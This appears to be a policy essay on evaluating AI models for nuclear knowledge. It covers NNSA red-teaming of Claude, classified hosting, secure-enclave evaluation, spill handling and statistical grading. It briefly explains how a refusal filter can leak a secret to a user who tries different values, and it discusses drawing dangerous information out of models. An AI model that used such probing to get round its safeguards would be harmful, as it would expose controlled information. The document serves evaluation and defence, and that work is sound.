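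Guidance for AI tools is less detailed. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns staff that AI tools may produce controlled information, but its one sentence on handling such outputs only requires spillage to follow the department's existing procedures. Its guidance on inputs is more useful. Staff who are unsure about a prompt must consult a derivative classifier or another classification specialist before using the tool, and they must consider prompts both individually and together, which is the idea behind compilation. The policy excludes basic and applied research and AI components of national security systems. An experimental test of a model's nuclear knowledge could easily be excluded, although the department's older security orders would still apply.

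The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) forbids agency staff to enter classified or controlled unclassified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or that otherwise lacks the necessary approval. The office distinguishes "open" systems, which may learn from their users, from "closed" ones, which don't. A closed system on a vendor's servers is still banned, because the ban also depends on where the information goes. The notice does not cover classified outputs, Restricted Data as such, or private companies, so an uncleared developer whose model produces a suspected secret has no official procedure written for its situation.

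### An output that looks too specific

Suppose an uncleared tester at an AI company asks a model for a general account of bell-casting. The output gives the tin content to one decimal place, a cooling schedule and a reason the handbook figure produces cracked bells, but she doesn't know whether any of it is true.

She should stop at that point, because asking "are you sure?", requesting more detail, or running the prompt another 20 times to check consistency could draw out more secrets. She should also pause the automatic jobs that would copy the output, such as the autograder, the shared dashboard and the nightly synchronisation. These steps are justified when the output gives both a specific value and a reason why the public value is wrong, since a real secret would probably look like that. One surprising number in an otherwise vague answer might not be enough.

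Next she restricts access to the run and writes a note that leaves out the technical content. The note records the time, the run ID, who has seen the output and where the copies are. These details cover many of the questions in the national instruction. She does not paste the output into an email to explain what worries her.

She phones the company's security officer or lawyer, who contacts the government. If the company has a federal contract, the officer or lawyer calls the contracting agency's security staff. If it has tested models with the NNSA, its contact there is a good person to call. Otherwise, the company can approach the Department of Energy's Office of Classification, describe the subject in general terms and ask for a secure way to hand over the material. A letter alone would be too slow, because the office aims to reply within 60 days.

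If a grader searched the web for the number, she would send the suspected secret to a search company, and asking a second AI model would send it to another vendor. A match would give her better reason to believe the output, but it would not make the information unclassified, and a note linking the output to the matching page would be more sensitive than either alone. She would learn very little from finding nothing, because a real secret and an invented number would both be missing from the web.

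Asking a cleared friend is no better, because a grader would have to repeat the output over an ordinary telephone and the friend is not free to answer. The friend may also have to report the conversation. Under the no-comment bulletin, the Department of Energy requires its cleared employees to report any of its classified information they encounter in the open literature, following department policies and local instructions.

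### Deleting or preserving the record

Leaving the output on an ordinary server risks exposing it to more people, but deleting it immediately would destroy the record investigators need to establish what the model wrote and who saw it. A company that deletes it before calling the government may also appear to be hiding something. Good-faith deletion would not be an offence under section 226 of the Act, but other laws on preserving evidence might apply.

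Ordinary deletion is also less effective than it seems. The national instruction lists deleting a file through the operating system as only the first of several remedies, the last of which is giving up the storage device. Deleting a file on one machine leaves the backups untouched, and if a model produced the answer, the next user may be able to get the same answer from it.

The company should isolate the record and leave it alone until an official gives instructions. It should suspend automatic deletion and copying of the affected files, and should not make an extra copy as evidence. The Committee on National Security Systems takes a similar approach for systems in agency-controlled space, where staff must isolate the spill immediately but can usually postpone sanitising the equipment until it leaves the agency's control. A private company's server room offers weaker protection than an agency's,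 so the company should press for a quick answer.

Cleaning up can attract attention too. Under the no-comment bulletin, cleared employees who have only read a document with classification markings online need not sanitise the computer, and doing so may be counterproductive because it draws attention to the document. An AI company that removes one afternoon's logs from a shared system can draw attention to them in the same way. Restricting access to the whole test project is less conspicuous.

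### Outside vendors and training data

Sensitive government files can easily reach an AI vendor. According to ITPro's *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*, the interim head of the US federal cybersecurity agency uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only". The uploads set off security alerts, and a review found that none of the files was classified. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI receives whatever people upload to the public version and may use it to improve responses for other users. A specialist quoted in ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026) said that nobody can fully verify what such a service retains or reuses.

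Those alerts were meant to catch government material leaving the agency. A private tester who sends 1,740 transcripts to another company's model for grading probably won't trigger an alert, since that is the normal way to use an autograder. For items near classified subjects, the tester should run the autograder on a machine with no outside connection. A vendor's promise not to train on the data is useful, but the data still leave the tester's control.

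The developer's own training process may be a greater danger. Developers often train models on past outputs, favoring those with high grades. If these include test transcripts, the model learns to repeat the answers an expert marked as correct. Training a model to refuse can cause a similar problem, because the examples of what to refuse may include the secret. A filter that blocks one exact percentage of tin also contains the answer, and a patient user might find it by trying different values. Developers should exclude test artifacts from training by default and build safeguards around whole topics.

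### Controls on unclassified nuclear information

Even if a derivative classifier decides that an output is unclassified, the tester might not be free to share it. The regulation at 10 CFR Part 810 controls assistance to foreign nuclear activities, including transfers of unclassified nuclear technology. A company can make such a transfer inside the United States by giving a foreign employee access to the technology. Part 810 exempts publicly available information, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers an unpublished result that a model derived from public sources. A company with foreign graders or overseas servers should settle this question before the test.

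Part 1017 protects Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which is certain government information about nuclear facilities, materials and weapons, including security measures. An output that a private model produces from public data is unlikely to qualify. Test items from a national laboratory might qualify, and the company would then have to limit access to them even though they are unclassified. In 2026 the Department of Energy tried to add expiry dates to a list of regulations, but neither part was on it.

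## Setting up the test on a classified system

A classified system is a computer network that the government has approved for classified information and closed to uncleared people. Running the model there solves much of the storage problem, because the system may lawfully hold both the model's classified answers and the answer key, and the graders may read both. But someone has to install the model on that network, and its developers can then no longer observe it.

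Cleared testers can instead leave the model on the developer's servers and send it unclassified prompts, as any customer would. Or the testers and the developer can use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that hides the model from the testers and the questions from the developer.

| | Copy on a classified system | Prompts to the ordinary service | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sees | Only what the government releases | Prompts and outputs, but no grades | The test program, but not the items |
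| Tester sees | Items, outputs and answer keys, and possibly the weights | Items, outputs and answer keys | Items, outputs and answer keys |
| Can be graded | Any item, including one that states Restricted Data | Items whose prompts and good answers are both unclassified | Any item, if the government approves the enclave for it |
| Main cost | Installation, delay and protecting the weights | The risk of a spill on the developer's servers | Both sides must approve every test program |

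### Copying the model

The developer delivers the model's weights and the software that runs them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. It takes much longer to agree on a contract, find enough suitable processors on a classified network, get the installation approved, and make the model run as well as it does on the developer's own systems.

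The copy of the model then stays on the classified system. Once testers have entered Restricted Data into it, they cannot send logs or grades back to the developer without a classification review. They also cannot return the weights if they have trained the model further on Restricted Data to see how much a little extra knowledge would help it.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has shown that a commercial model can be hosted on a classified network. *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2025) reports that the laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network early in 2025 and by August was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on it. Researchers at all three NNSA weapons laboratories share the machine. Planned uses include studying how plutonium ages and checking guardrails against biological threats.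 The announcement does not mention testing what the models know about nuclear weapons, so it is evidence only that hosting is feasible.

A research installation could also host a test, but the testers would have to block the model's access to the laboratory's files. A model that can search a weapons archive may answer every item correctly by looking up the answers, which no outside user could do.

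The developer's main worry is theft of the model's weights. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that closed networks can still be attacked, and that the less restricted computers around them give intruders more ways in. It adds that the government might mistake an attempt to steal commercial secrets for spying on nuclear systems, and retaliate more strongly. These warnings concern broad research partnerships with a lot of shared data. Installing a single copy on an isolated network for a test exposes the developer to much less risk.

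### NNSA's tests of Claude

The best-known classified test of this kind began in April 2024, when NNSA experts started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to get dangerous information out of the model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that they worked in a Top Secret environment, and that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before. The pilot was to run until February 2025 so that the NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

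Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. According to WIRED, the government did the work on Amazon's Top Secret cloud servers, which the Department of Energy already had when it began working with Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a 2013 agreement with the intelligence agencies allowed classified material in Amazon's cloud, and that Amazon spent the following years building secure systems for them. By October 2025 the NNSA had tested successive Claude models in its secure cloud, according to the company official quoted in WIRED.

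In November 2024, Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA did, and the company later wrote that NNSA staff had red-teamed its models for a year and that the evaluations were continuing.

Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, and public accounts do not give the number of test items, the grading method or a score. They also do not establish that the testers used Restricted Data, because the Top Secret label indicates the level of protection, not the test's contents. The NNSA did learn enough to give Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level its staff could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations.

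### Sending prompts to the ordinary service

Testing the developer's ordinary service is much simpler. A cleared tester sends prompts from an unclassified computer, then copies the outputs to a classified system and grades them there against the real answer key. She can test a new model on the day it comes out, with its web search and safeguards in place. The developer's logs contain her questions and the model's answers, but not her grades.

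The cleared tester's questions cannot contain Restricted Data, so she cannot give the model part of a secret and ask it to continue. The answers are a bigger problem. Under the imaginary law on bell-casting, if she asks for the percentage of tin and the model answers correctly, the developer's server then holds a classified fact. An uncleared tester might cause such a spill by accident, but the cleared tester asks the question knowing that the model may be right, so her security officer would probably forbid it.

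A cleared expert can also ask the AI for things that are useful to a bell-founder but not secret, such as the arithmetic for scaling up a published recipe, a plan for buying ordinary equipment, or the mistake in a textbook exercise. Her clearance helps here because she knows which of these steps delay a real foundry and can give them more weight in the score, whereas an uncleared expert has to guess. Her weights would stay on the classified system.

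The expert's follow-up questions can reveal her grades. If she presses the model when its answer is wrong and moves on when it is right, anyone at the company who reads the log can work out which answers she thought were right. If she chooses among eight possible follow-ups according to what she knows, each choice can reveal up to log2(8), or 3, bits of information. She can avoid this by fixing all the prompts in advance, or by having an uncleared colleague who never sees the grades write the follow-ups, but both methods lose much of the benefit of having an expert in the conversation.

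### Hiding the model and the questions from each other

A secure enclave is meant for two parties who do not want to show each other their data. The processor encrypts the enclave's contents, so even the owner of the machine cannot read them. It also signs a record of the software it has loaded, and each party can check that record before sending anything.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied the questions. The test had four steps:

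1. Each side put up an invented stand-in for its secret, with the same format, so that a researcher could write a test program without seeing the real thing.
2. The researcher submitted the program with rules on what could go in, what could come out and when it could run.
3. Staff on both sides read the program and signed it.
4. Both sides sent their real material to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The program ran, the results went only to the researcher, and the enclave erased what was left and shut down.

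In the pilot, with everybody on one call, writing, approving and running the program took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The "secret" model was GPT-2, an old public model, and the questions were five rows from a biology dataset. The pilot therefore showed that two organisations can agree on a joint test, but not that the method works for a large model.

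Trask and colleagues identify two problems that would matter more with a full-size model. The researcher could see the model's architecture (how its parts connect), which a developer would normally keep secret. A large model also needs many processors, and an observer might learn something about the model from the timing of the messages between them.

The procedure suits a fixed set of questions better than a conversation. One approved program can send all 87 items of a test. But if a tester changed the program after each reply, and each change took another 28 minutes, 50 rounds would take about 23 hours.

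Encrypting a question that contains Restricted Data does not make it unclassified, so the government would have to approve the enclave before anyone put the question into it. The government would also have to trust the service that checks the processor's signature, which Nvidia and Microsoft ran in the pilot. As with a classified network, a company's staff cannot look into the enclave to see how their model failed.

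A classified network already protects the government's secrets, so enclaves add little protection for those, but they could do more to protect the developer's. A company that refuses to hand over its model weights might agree to put them in an enclave inside a classified network, where the government could query the model but not copy it. The pilot used Microsoft's commercial cloud and did not test this arrangement.

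CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is working on the same idea. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces a research agreement on tests in which the data, the model or the questions must stay confidential, and lists national security as one possible reason for confidentiality. The two organisations will use OpenMined's software, and CAISI expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't mention nuclear questions or classified systems.

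### The 2024 memorandum and what remains of it

In an October national security memorandum, the White House (2024) ordered a permanent capability to test AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. It gave the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to "seek to develop" a way to do this quickly and systematically. The facilities had to run both classified and unclassified tests, "including using restricted data". The NNSA also had to write automated tests and keep them up to date, build an interface for human red-teaming, and prepare the technical and legal means of moving government, open-weight and proprietary models to its machines.

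Within 180 days, the department was to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after the NNSA received it at the right classification level. Testers were to examine the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more capable. Each year, the department was to send the President a summary of the findings, recommend any corrective action (including steps to prevent disclosure of Restricted Data) and assess whether the testing methods were good enough. It also had to share results with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) within 30 days, subject to the classification rules.

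That instruction is no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The public text contains no order to test models for nuclear risk. A classified annex, due within 90 days, could contain one, but outsiders cannot check.

The repeal ended the deadlines and the yearly report but did not forbid the tests. The NNSA had started testing Claude six months before the 2024 memorandum, so it evidently did not need a presidential order. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request to Congress, still includes money for experts who can carry out "timely evaluations" of frontier models at appropriate classification levels. It also repeats the 2024 memorandum's phrase about a model's nuclear "knowledge,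 capabilities, and implications". But the department probably wrote the request before the June repeal, so it is weaker evidence of what has happened since.

The budget request gives the best public account of what the NNSA has built. The agency's Nuclear Threat Science programme leads its work on how AI changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The programme has classified computing facilities, draws on five national laboratories, and plans to "advance" a framework for assessing how AI improves adversaries' nuclear capabilities. The department asked for $200.1 million for the whole programme, up from $148.0 million. The programme also assesses foreign and improvised weapons, and the department gives no separate figure for AI.

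It is harder to tell whether the NNSA ever had the fast, routine service that the White House ordered in 2024. The public record shows no evaluation finished within the 30 days. In December 2025 the NNSA was still asking companies and universities for ideas on classified environments for developing and deploying AI, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). That request covered much more than testing, but it suggests the agency did not yet have all the facilities it wanted.

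### CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409

Most of the newer arrangements for classified testing do not mention nuclear weapons.

| Document | What it provides for | Nuclear testing in the public text |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum, October 2024 (repealed) | Classified and unclassified tests by the NNSA | Yes |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Tests before and after release, with support for classified environments | Not mentioned |
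| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Classified tests of cyber capabilities | Not mentioned |
| White House memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026 | General testing methods for national security systems | Not mentioned |
| Department of Energy budget request for 2027 | Experts to evaluate frontier models | Yes |

NIST announced on 5 May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

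According to NIST's announcement, the agreements "support testing in classified environments", which does not commit anyone to a particular test. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* goes further and reports that the models will undergo such testing. The 2024 memorandum assigned cyber, biological and chemical threats to CAISI's predecessor and left nuclear ones to the NNSA. If CAISI's agreements lead to nuclear tests, the NNSA will probably still have to supply the questions and the graders.

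Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order requires nothing of developers and rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

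A developer that joins the scheme will have some practice giving the government early access, and the NNSA could ask to test the model during the same period. But the order does not provide for this, and 30 days is a short time to move a model to a second agency's network and test it there.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and no financial stake in the result. An extra assessor would add time and cost. The criticism applies at least as well to tests of nuclear knowledge, where nearly everyone who knows the answers works for the NNSA or its laboratories. One laboratory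 could grade a sample of another's outputs, which would catch careless errors but not mistaken beliefs that both share.

Developers in a dispute with the government face another risk under NSPM-11, which directs agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for "test and evaluation arrangements". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported an escalating dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. It is unclear whether that dispute affected the NNSA's work, but a safety test should not depend on whether a company and the government are on good terms.

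### What testers lose on the classified side

Few people with a clearance and nuclear expertise also know how to draw out a model's abilities. A skilled tester rewords questions, splits a task into steps, gives the model tools and asks many times. Suppose a model names the right percentage of tin in one attempt out of ten. A tester who asks once has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the right answer, and one who asks 20 times has an 88 per cent chance. A cleared bell-founder who is new to AI might ask once, get a wrong answer and report that the model knows nothing. (A model that is right one time in ten is also less useful to an amateur, so testers should record how often it succeeds as well as whether it does.)

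The government has acknowledged the shortage. The 2024 memorandum suggested faster security clearances for AI specialists, and NSPM-11 orders the creation of a reserve of outside experts. A developer can also nominate some of its own staff for clearances. Those employees could help run the test, but they could not explain the classified results to uncleared colleagues.

A model tested on a classified system may also lose access to its tools. On its ordinary service, it may search the web, run code and use software that its developer has refined for months. A classified network is normally cut off from the internet, and testers have to get approval for each program they bring in. A low score may then reflect only the missing tools. The Energy Department is also concerned with what models can do with tools, and its budget request includes money to study how AI combined with openly available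 computer codes could help an adversary. Testers can load a saved collection of public documents and codes onto the classified system, but someone has to choose them, and a cleared person's choices may give the model a hint.

The safeguards may be missing too. Developers often filter prompts and outputs with separate programs that are not included with the model weights. Testing the model without these filters measures what the model itself can answer, which may differ from what users can get through the public service. Both results are useful, as long as evaluators make clear which one they are reporting.

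The tested model is usually older than the latest release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was five months old when Axios described the NNSA's pilot, and would have been eight months old when the pilot was due to end. The 2024 memorandum's 30-day limit would not have removed this lag, because the 30 days began only once the NNSA had the model at the right classification level. If installation takes 60 days and testing another 30, a developer that releases a new model every two months will have replaced the tested one before the result arrives. NSPM-11 orders agencies to buy new models faster to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. Starting the transfer before release would help more, where the developer agrees to it.

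Developer staff are also not allowed to read the outputs, and this can spoil the test. If somebody installs the model with the wrong settings, it may cut its answers short or misread the questions, and the graders may conclude that it lacks the knowledge. The developer's engineers would recognise the fault in minutes if they could see the outputs.

It is sensible to run a set of unclassified questions on both systems first and have the engineers compare the results. The 1,239 civil nuclear questions from Los Alamos would be suitable. If a model scores 79 per cent on the developer's servers, the standard error for a set that size is about 1.2 percentage points, so a score of 75 per cent on the classified copy would be a good reason to check the installation before running any classified questions.

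## Scoring by cleared experts, and the precedent of the Nth Country Experiment

Cleared experts working on a classified system can lawfully compare a model's answer with the answer key, but their grades can still be wrong. The best documented case of such grading is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, ran from 1964 to 1967. The laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no weapons experience could produce a credible design from public sources. "Nth country" was then the term for the next state to acquire nuclear weapons.

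### The rules of the experiment

According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both just earned doctorates, began working half-time on the design in May 1964. Robert Selden joined full-time the following March, and Pipkorn later left. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the final report came in December 1966, after about three person-years of work.

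The physicists used only public sources, but they needed Q clearances because their own design would be born secret. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) and *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) both give this reason.

The three physicists worked inside the laboratory and could easily have picked up real secrets, so the managers isolated them from other staff. They also had them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Specialists supplied the results of calculations and experiments that the physicists requested, but could not volunteer anything. Dobson and colleagues compare the specialists to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is heading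 the wrong way.

Written exchanges left a complete record, but the physicists spent a great deal of time wording requests and interpreting replies. Early on, they postponed or dropped some questions because they did not want to look foolish in front of senior staff. Frank adds that they never had to explain and defend their ideas to equally talented colleagues with different backgrounds. The experiment may therefore have understated what the same three people could have done in a normal laboratory.

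They also kept a log of possible leaks, including what each man had known beforehand, which buildings he had entered and what colleagues had said to him in passing. When an odd paperweight on somebody's desk made them speculate, they deliberately did not ask what it was. They noted that the remarks they recorded mattered only because the speakers knew about weapon design. A tester can keep a similar log for an AI model, listing the documents, tools and follow-up questions that might have given it a hint.

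### The critique and the verdict

Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reviewed the design. They recalculated its performance with computer codes the authors did not have, and their results disagreed with two of the authors' figures. In places they could not reconstruct how the authors had reached a prediction, and they wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. They also suspected that the authors had made some choices out of scientific interest, when a real government might have preferred quick results. That last criticism concerns the design's usefulness to a government rather than its correctness.

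Accounts differ on when Dobson and Selden learned the verdict. In interviews decades later, cited by the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, they said they found out only after their final briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the weapons designer who had edited their reports, then told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". But according to the 1969 report, they received results in April 1967, when the laboratory's test group told them to assume that a test had taken place and gave them its outcome. On 10 April the committee held a small party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". A report from the time is generally better evidence than a memory, but the two accounts are compatible if the April results were only partial. The redactions make that impossible to check.

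The laboratory still kept its secrets from the authors while they toured government offices to present their work. Frank asked the audiences, who all had clearances, not to reveal or imply classified information in their questions. The authors did not have an open discussion with the staff until September 1968.

Frank also told the audiences that two facts were unclassified: the experiment had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. Almost any further detail was Secret Restricted Data, so the laboratory had in effect released only a pass/fail result.

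In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Alex Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubted that the public record shows the design even passed. He pointed out that the unredacted sentences of the critique are about disagreement and overconfidence, and that only the authors call the design credible. The best evidence of success was Frank's vague remark, as Dobson remembered it, that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein objected to people citing the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design, though he did not claim that the design was a failure. Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, comes close to citing it that way when he concludes that the three "could design a working atom bomb".

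The documents that the National Security Archive posted in January 2025 partly resolve this doubt. They include the 1969 report, in which Frank tells officials that the experiment succeeded, and a State Department notice of a briefing that describes the design as "workable". The claim of success therefore dates from the 1960s and doesn't depend on later memory. But the official who wrote the notice was repeating what he had heard at a briefing, and the Energy Department removed most of the technical evidence from both laboratory reports. The designers also said that nobody had given them an exact definition of the "militarily significant yield" they were supposed to achieve. We know that Livermore considered the design a success, but not by what standard or by how much.

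When asked whether any three physicists could have achieved the same result, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment also left out engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material, so it tested only what strong physicists can do on paper.

### What the graders need to decide

The NNSA's method for scoring AI models is not public, and no comparable account of it exists. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks. The summary of risk evaluations in its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 names chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear ones.

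Newer government tests are no more open. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework the administration finalised in August 2026 is confidential and that nobody has to publish results. It is unclear whether the NNSA still tests Claude. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reports that the president directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology.

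A cleared team that had to design its own scoring would first need to decide what to score. An output can be correct, absent from public sources, or helpful to someone trying to do the job, and it may have some of these qualities without the others. In the imaginary country where bell-casting is secret, for example, the handbooks list 20 per cent tin but the government foundry uses 22.

| Output | Correct? | Absent from public sources? | Would it help a would-be founder? |
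|---|---|---|---|
| "Use 22 per cent tin" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Use 21.5 per cent tin" | No | Yes | Probably, as it is closer than the handbooks |
| A published recipe, correctly scaled up for a larger bell | Yes | No | Yes, if he cannot do the arithmetic |
| The foundry's internal name for its alloy | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team combines everything into one accuracy score, the alloy's name earns a point and the near miss earns nothing. Two models could both score 40 per cent, one by repeating handbooks and the other by reproducing secrets. It is better to record the three judgments separately for every output.

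Correctness is the easiest of these to grade because the graders have the answer key. Where they can, they should also calculate, as Eby and Germain did, because a calculation requires definite numbers and is not influenced by fluent writing.

Someone has to check whether an answer is public without entering the model's output into a search engine. One way is to give an uncleared librarian only the question, provided it is unclassified, and ask what has been published on it. A cleared colleague then compares the librarian's findings with the outputs. Livermore also assessed the literature separately, in short appendices by its own specialists on the technology available in unclassified sources. Burr notes that the government still withholds the experimenters' bibliography, although every item in it was unclassified. The bibliography is probably more useful than the same titles in a library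 catalogue because it shows which sources people who succeeded had used.

Whether an output would help depends on who receives it. A physicist in the top quarter of his profession may gain nothing from a worked textbook problem that would save an amateur a month. Graders therefore need a description of the user, and they should name the step that the output would save that user. The most direct test would repeat the Nth Country Experiment with two similar teams, one with the model and one without. But the original experiment took one team three person-years, and every participant in a repeat would need a clearance. In most tests, graders will have to estimate helpfulness, and they should record the estimate as an opinion.

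### Graders who know too much

Uncleared graders tend to pass wrong answers that sound plausible, because they have no answer key. Cleared graders can instead credit an output with details they supplied themselves. Suppose the handbooks recommend 20 percent tin, the correct figure is 22, and a model writes, "Use rather more tin than the handbooks advise." A metal founder who knows the correct figure may read it into the answer and pass the output, but a reader without the key learns only that 20 percent is too low.

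A precise rubric, finished before anyone sees an output, reduces this bias. It should state how close a figure must be to the correct one and how to score a range. If everybody knows that the percentage is a whole number from 16 to 35, an answer of "18 to 25" narrows 20 candidates to eight. That gives the reader about 1.3 of the 4.3 bits needed to identify the secret. Partial credit seems reasonable for such an answer, but a grader without a rule might give it anything from zero to full marks.

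The team can also divide the grading between two people. A cleared reader who has not seen the key reads each output and fills in a form with entries such as "tin content stated: none". A second person, who never sees the output, compares the form with the key. This takes more time, and it works better for facts and figures than for a long plan whose quality depends on how the steps fit together.

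The best check is to mix in answers of known quality. Suppose a colleague who will not be grading adds 30 controls to 50 model outputs. Ten of the controls are right, ten are wrong, and ten are answers that an uncleared engineer compiled from public sources. The colleague edits the controls to match the model's style and shuffles all 80 answers. The graders do not know which answers are controls or which company made the model.

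They pass 23 of the 50 model outputs, or 46 per cent. They also pass nine of the ten right controls and three of the ten wrong ones. The standard correction for graders' errors then gives

share right = (0.46 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.27.

The model's real score is probably nearer 27 per cent than 46.

Ten controls of each kind are too few, because three passes among ten wrong controls are consistent with a true error rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. With 30 passes among 100 wrong controls, the range would be about 21 to 40 per cent, and the corrected score would still run from 12 to 36 per cent. Wrong controls are easy to produce, since the colleague can alter one figure in a right answer. Some should be vague rather than false, to detect a founder who supplies the missing number himself.

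The public-source controls show how much a person could work out using a library. If the graders pass 40 per cent of those and 46 per cent of the model's outputs, the model may save its users time, but there is little sign that it gives them information they couldn't find in a library.

Eby and Germain reviewed a single design, knew where it came from, and had no deliberately flawed designs to compare it with.

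The answer key can also be wrong. Wellerstein observes that American and Soviet designers gained confidence in their weapons through thousands of test explosions, which they used to calibrate their equations. Cleared experts may disagree on questions that no test has settled. They should answer every item independently before the model does, and set aside any they cannot agree on.

### When two graders disagree

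Suppose two cleared graders judge the same 50 outputs without consulting each other.

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| First grader fails | 7 | 20 | 27 |
| Total | 22 | 28 | 50 |

The two graders gave the model similar total scores, 46 and 44 per cent, but they graded 15 of the outputs differently. The totals alone don't show how much they disagreed.

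They agree on 35 of 50, or 70 per cent. Some of that is luck. If they had passed 46 and 44 per cent of the outputs at random, they would both have passed 0.46 × 0.44 = 20 per cent and both failed 0.54 × 0.56 = 30 per cent, so they would have agreed about half the time. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.700 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39.

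A kappa of 0 means the graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. A kappa of 0.39 is only "fair" on one common scale. The estimate is also rough with 50 outputs, and its 95 per cent range is about 0.14 to 0.65.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the outputs are wrong. Suppose the two graders both pass one output, both fail 43, and each pass three that the other fails. They agree on 88 per cent of the outputs, but chance alone would give 85 per cent, so kappa is only 0.18. The low figure fairly reflects their disagreement over passes, since they agreed on only one of the seven outputs that either passed. But it does not mean they were careless with the 43 they both failed, so a team should look at the whole table as well as kappa.

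In the original example, the model's score could be from 30 per cent, if both graders must pass an output, to 60 per cent, if one pass is enough. Averaging the two graders' scores would hide this range. The team should read the 15 disputed outputs and find out why the graders disagreed. If most of these outputs are vague, the rubric probably needs a stricter rule about vague answers, and the graders should regrade all 50, because both may have passed other vague answers. If the rule is clear and they still disagree, a third expert can decide. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the graders are right, since they may share the same mistakes.

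### When no output is correct

If the graders find no correct output among 30, the model may still be able to do the task. A model that is right with probability p each time has a (1 − p)^30 chance of producing no correct output in 30, and that chance is still 5 per cent when p is 0.095. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on the true success rate is therefore about 9.5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs approximates this limit, giving 3/30, or 10 per cent. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, the team would need about 300 outputs, all of them incorrect.

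This assumes that the outputs are independent. If the 30 are really six items with five attempts each, and the model always gets an item right or always gets it wrong, the team has only six observations, and the limit rises from 9.5 to 39 per cent. If the graders recognise only 80 per cent of correct outputs, the limit for 30 independent outputs rises to about 12 per cent. With none of the 30 outputs graded correct, the data support the claim that the model's success rate on these questions is probably below about 10 per cent.

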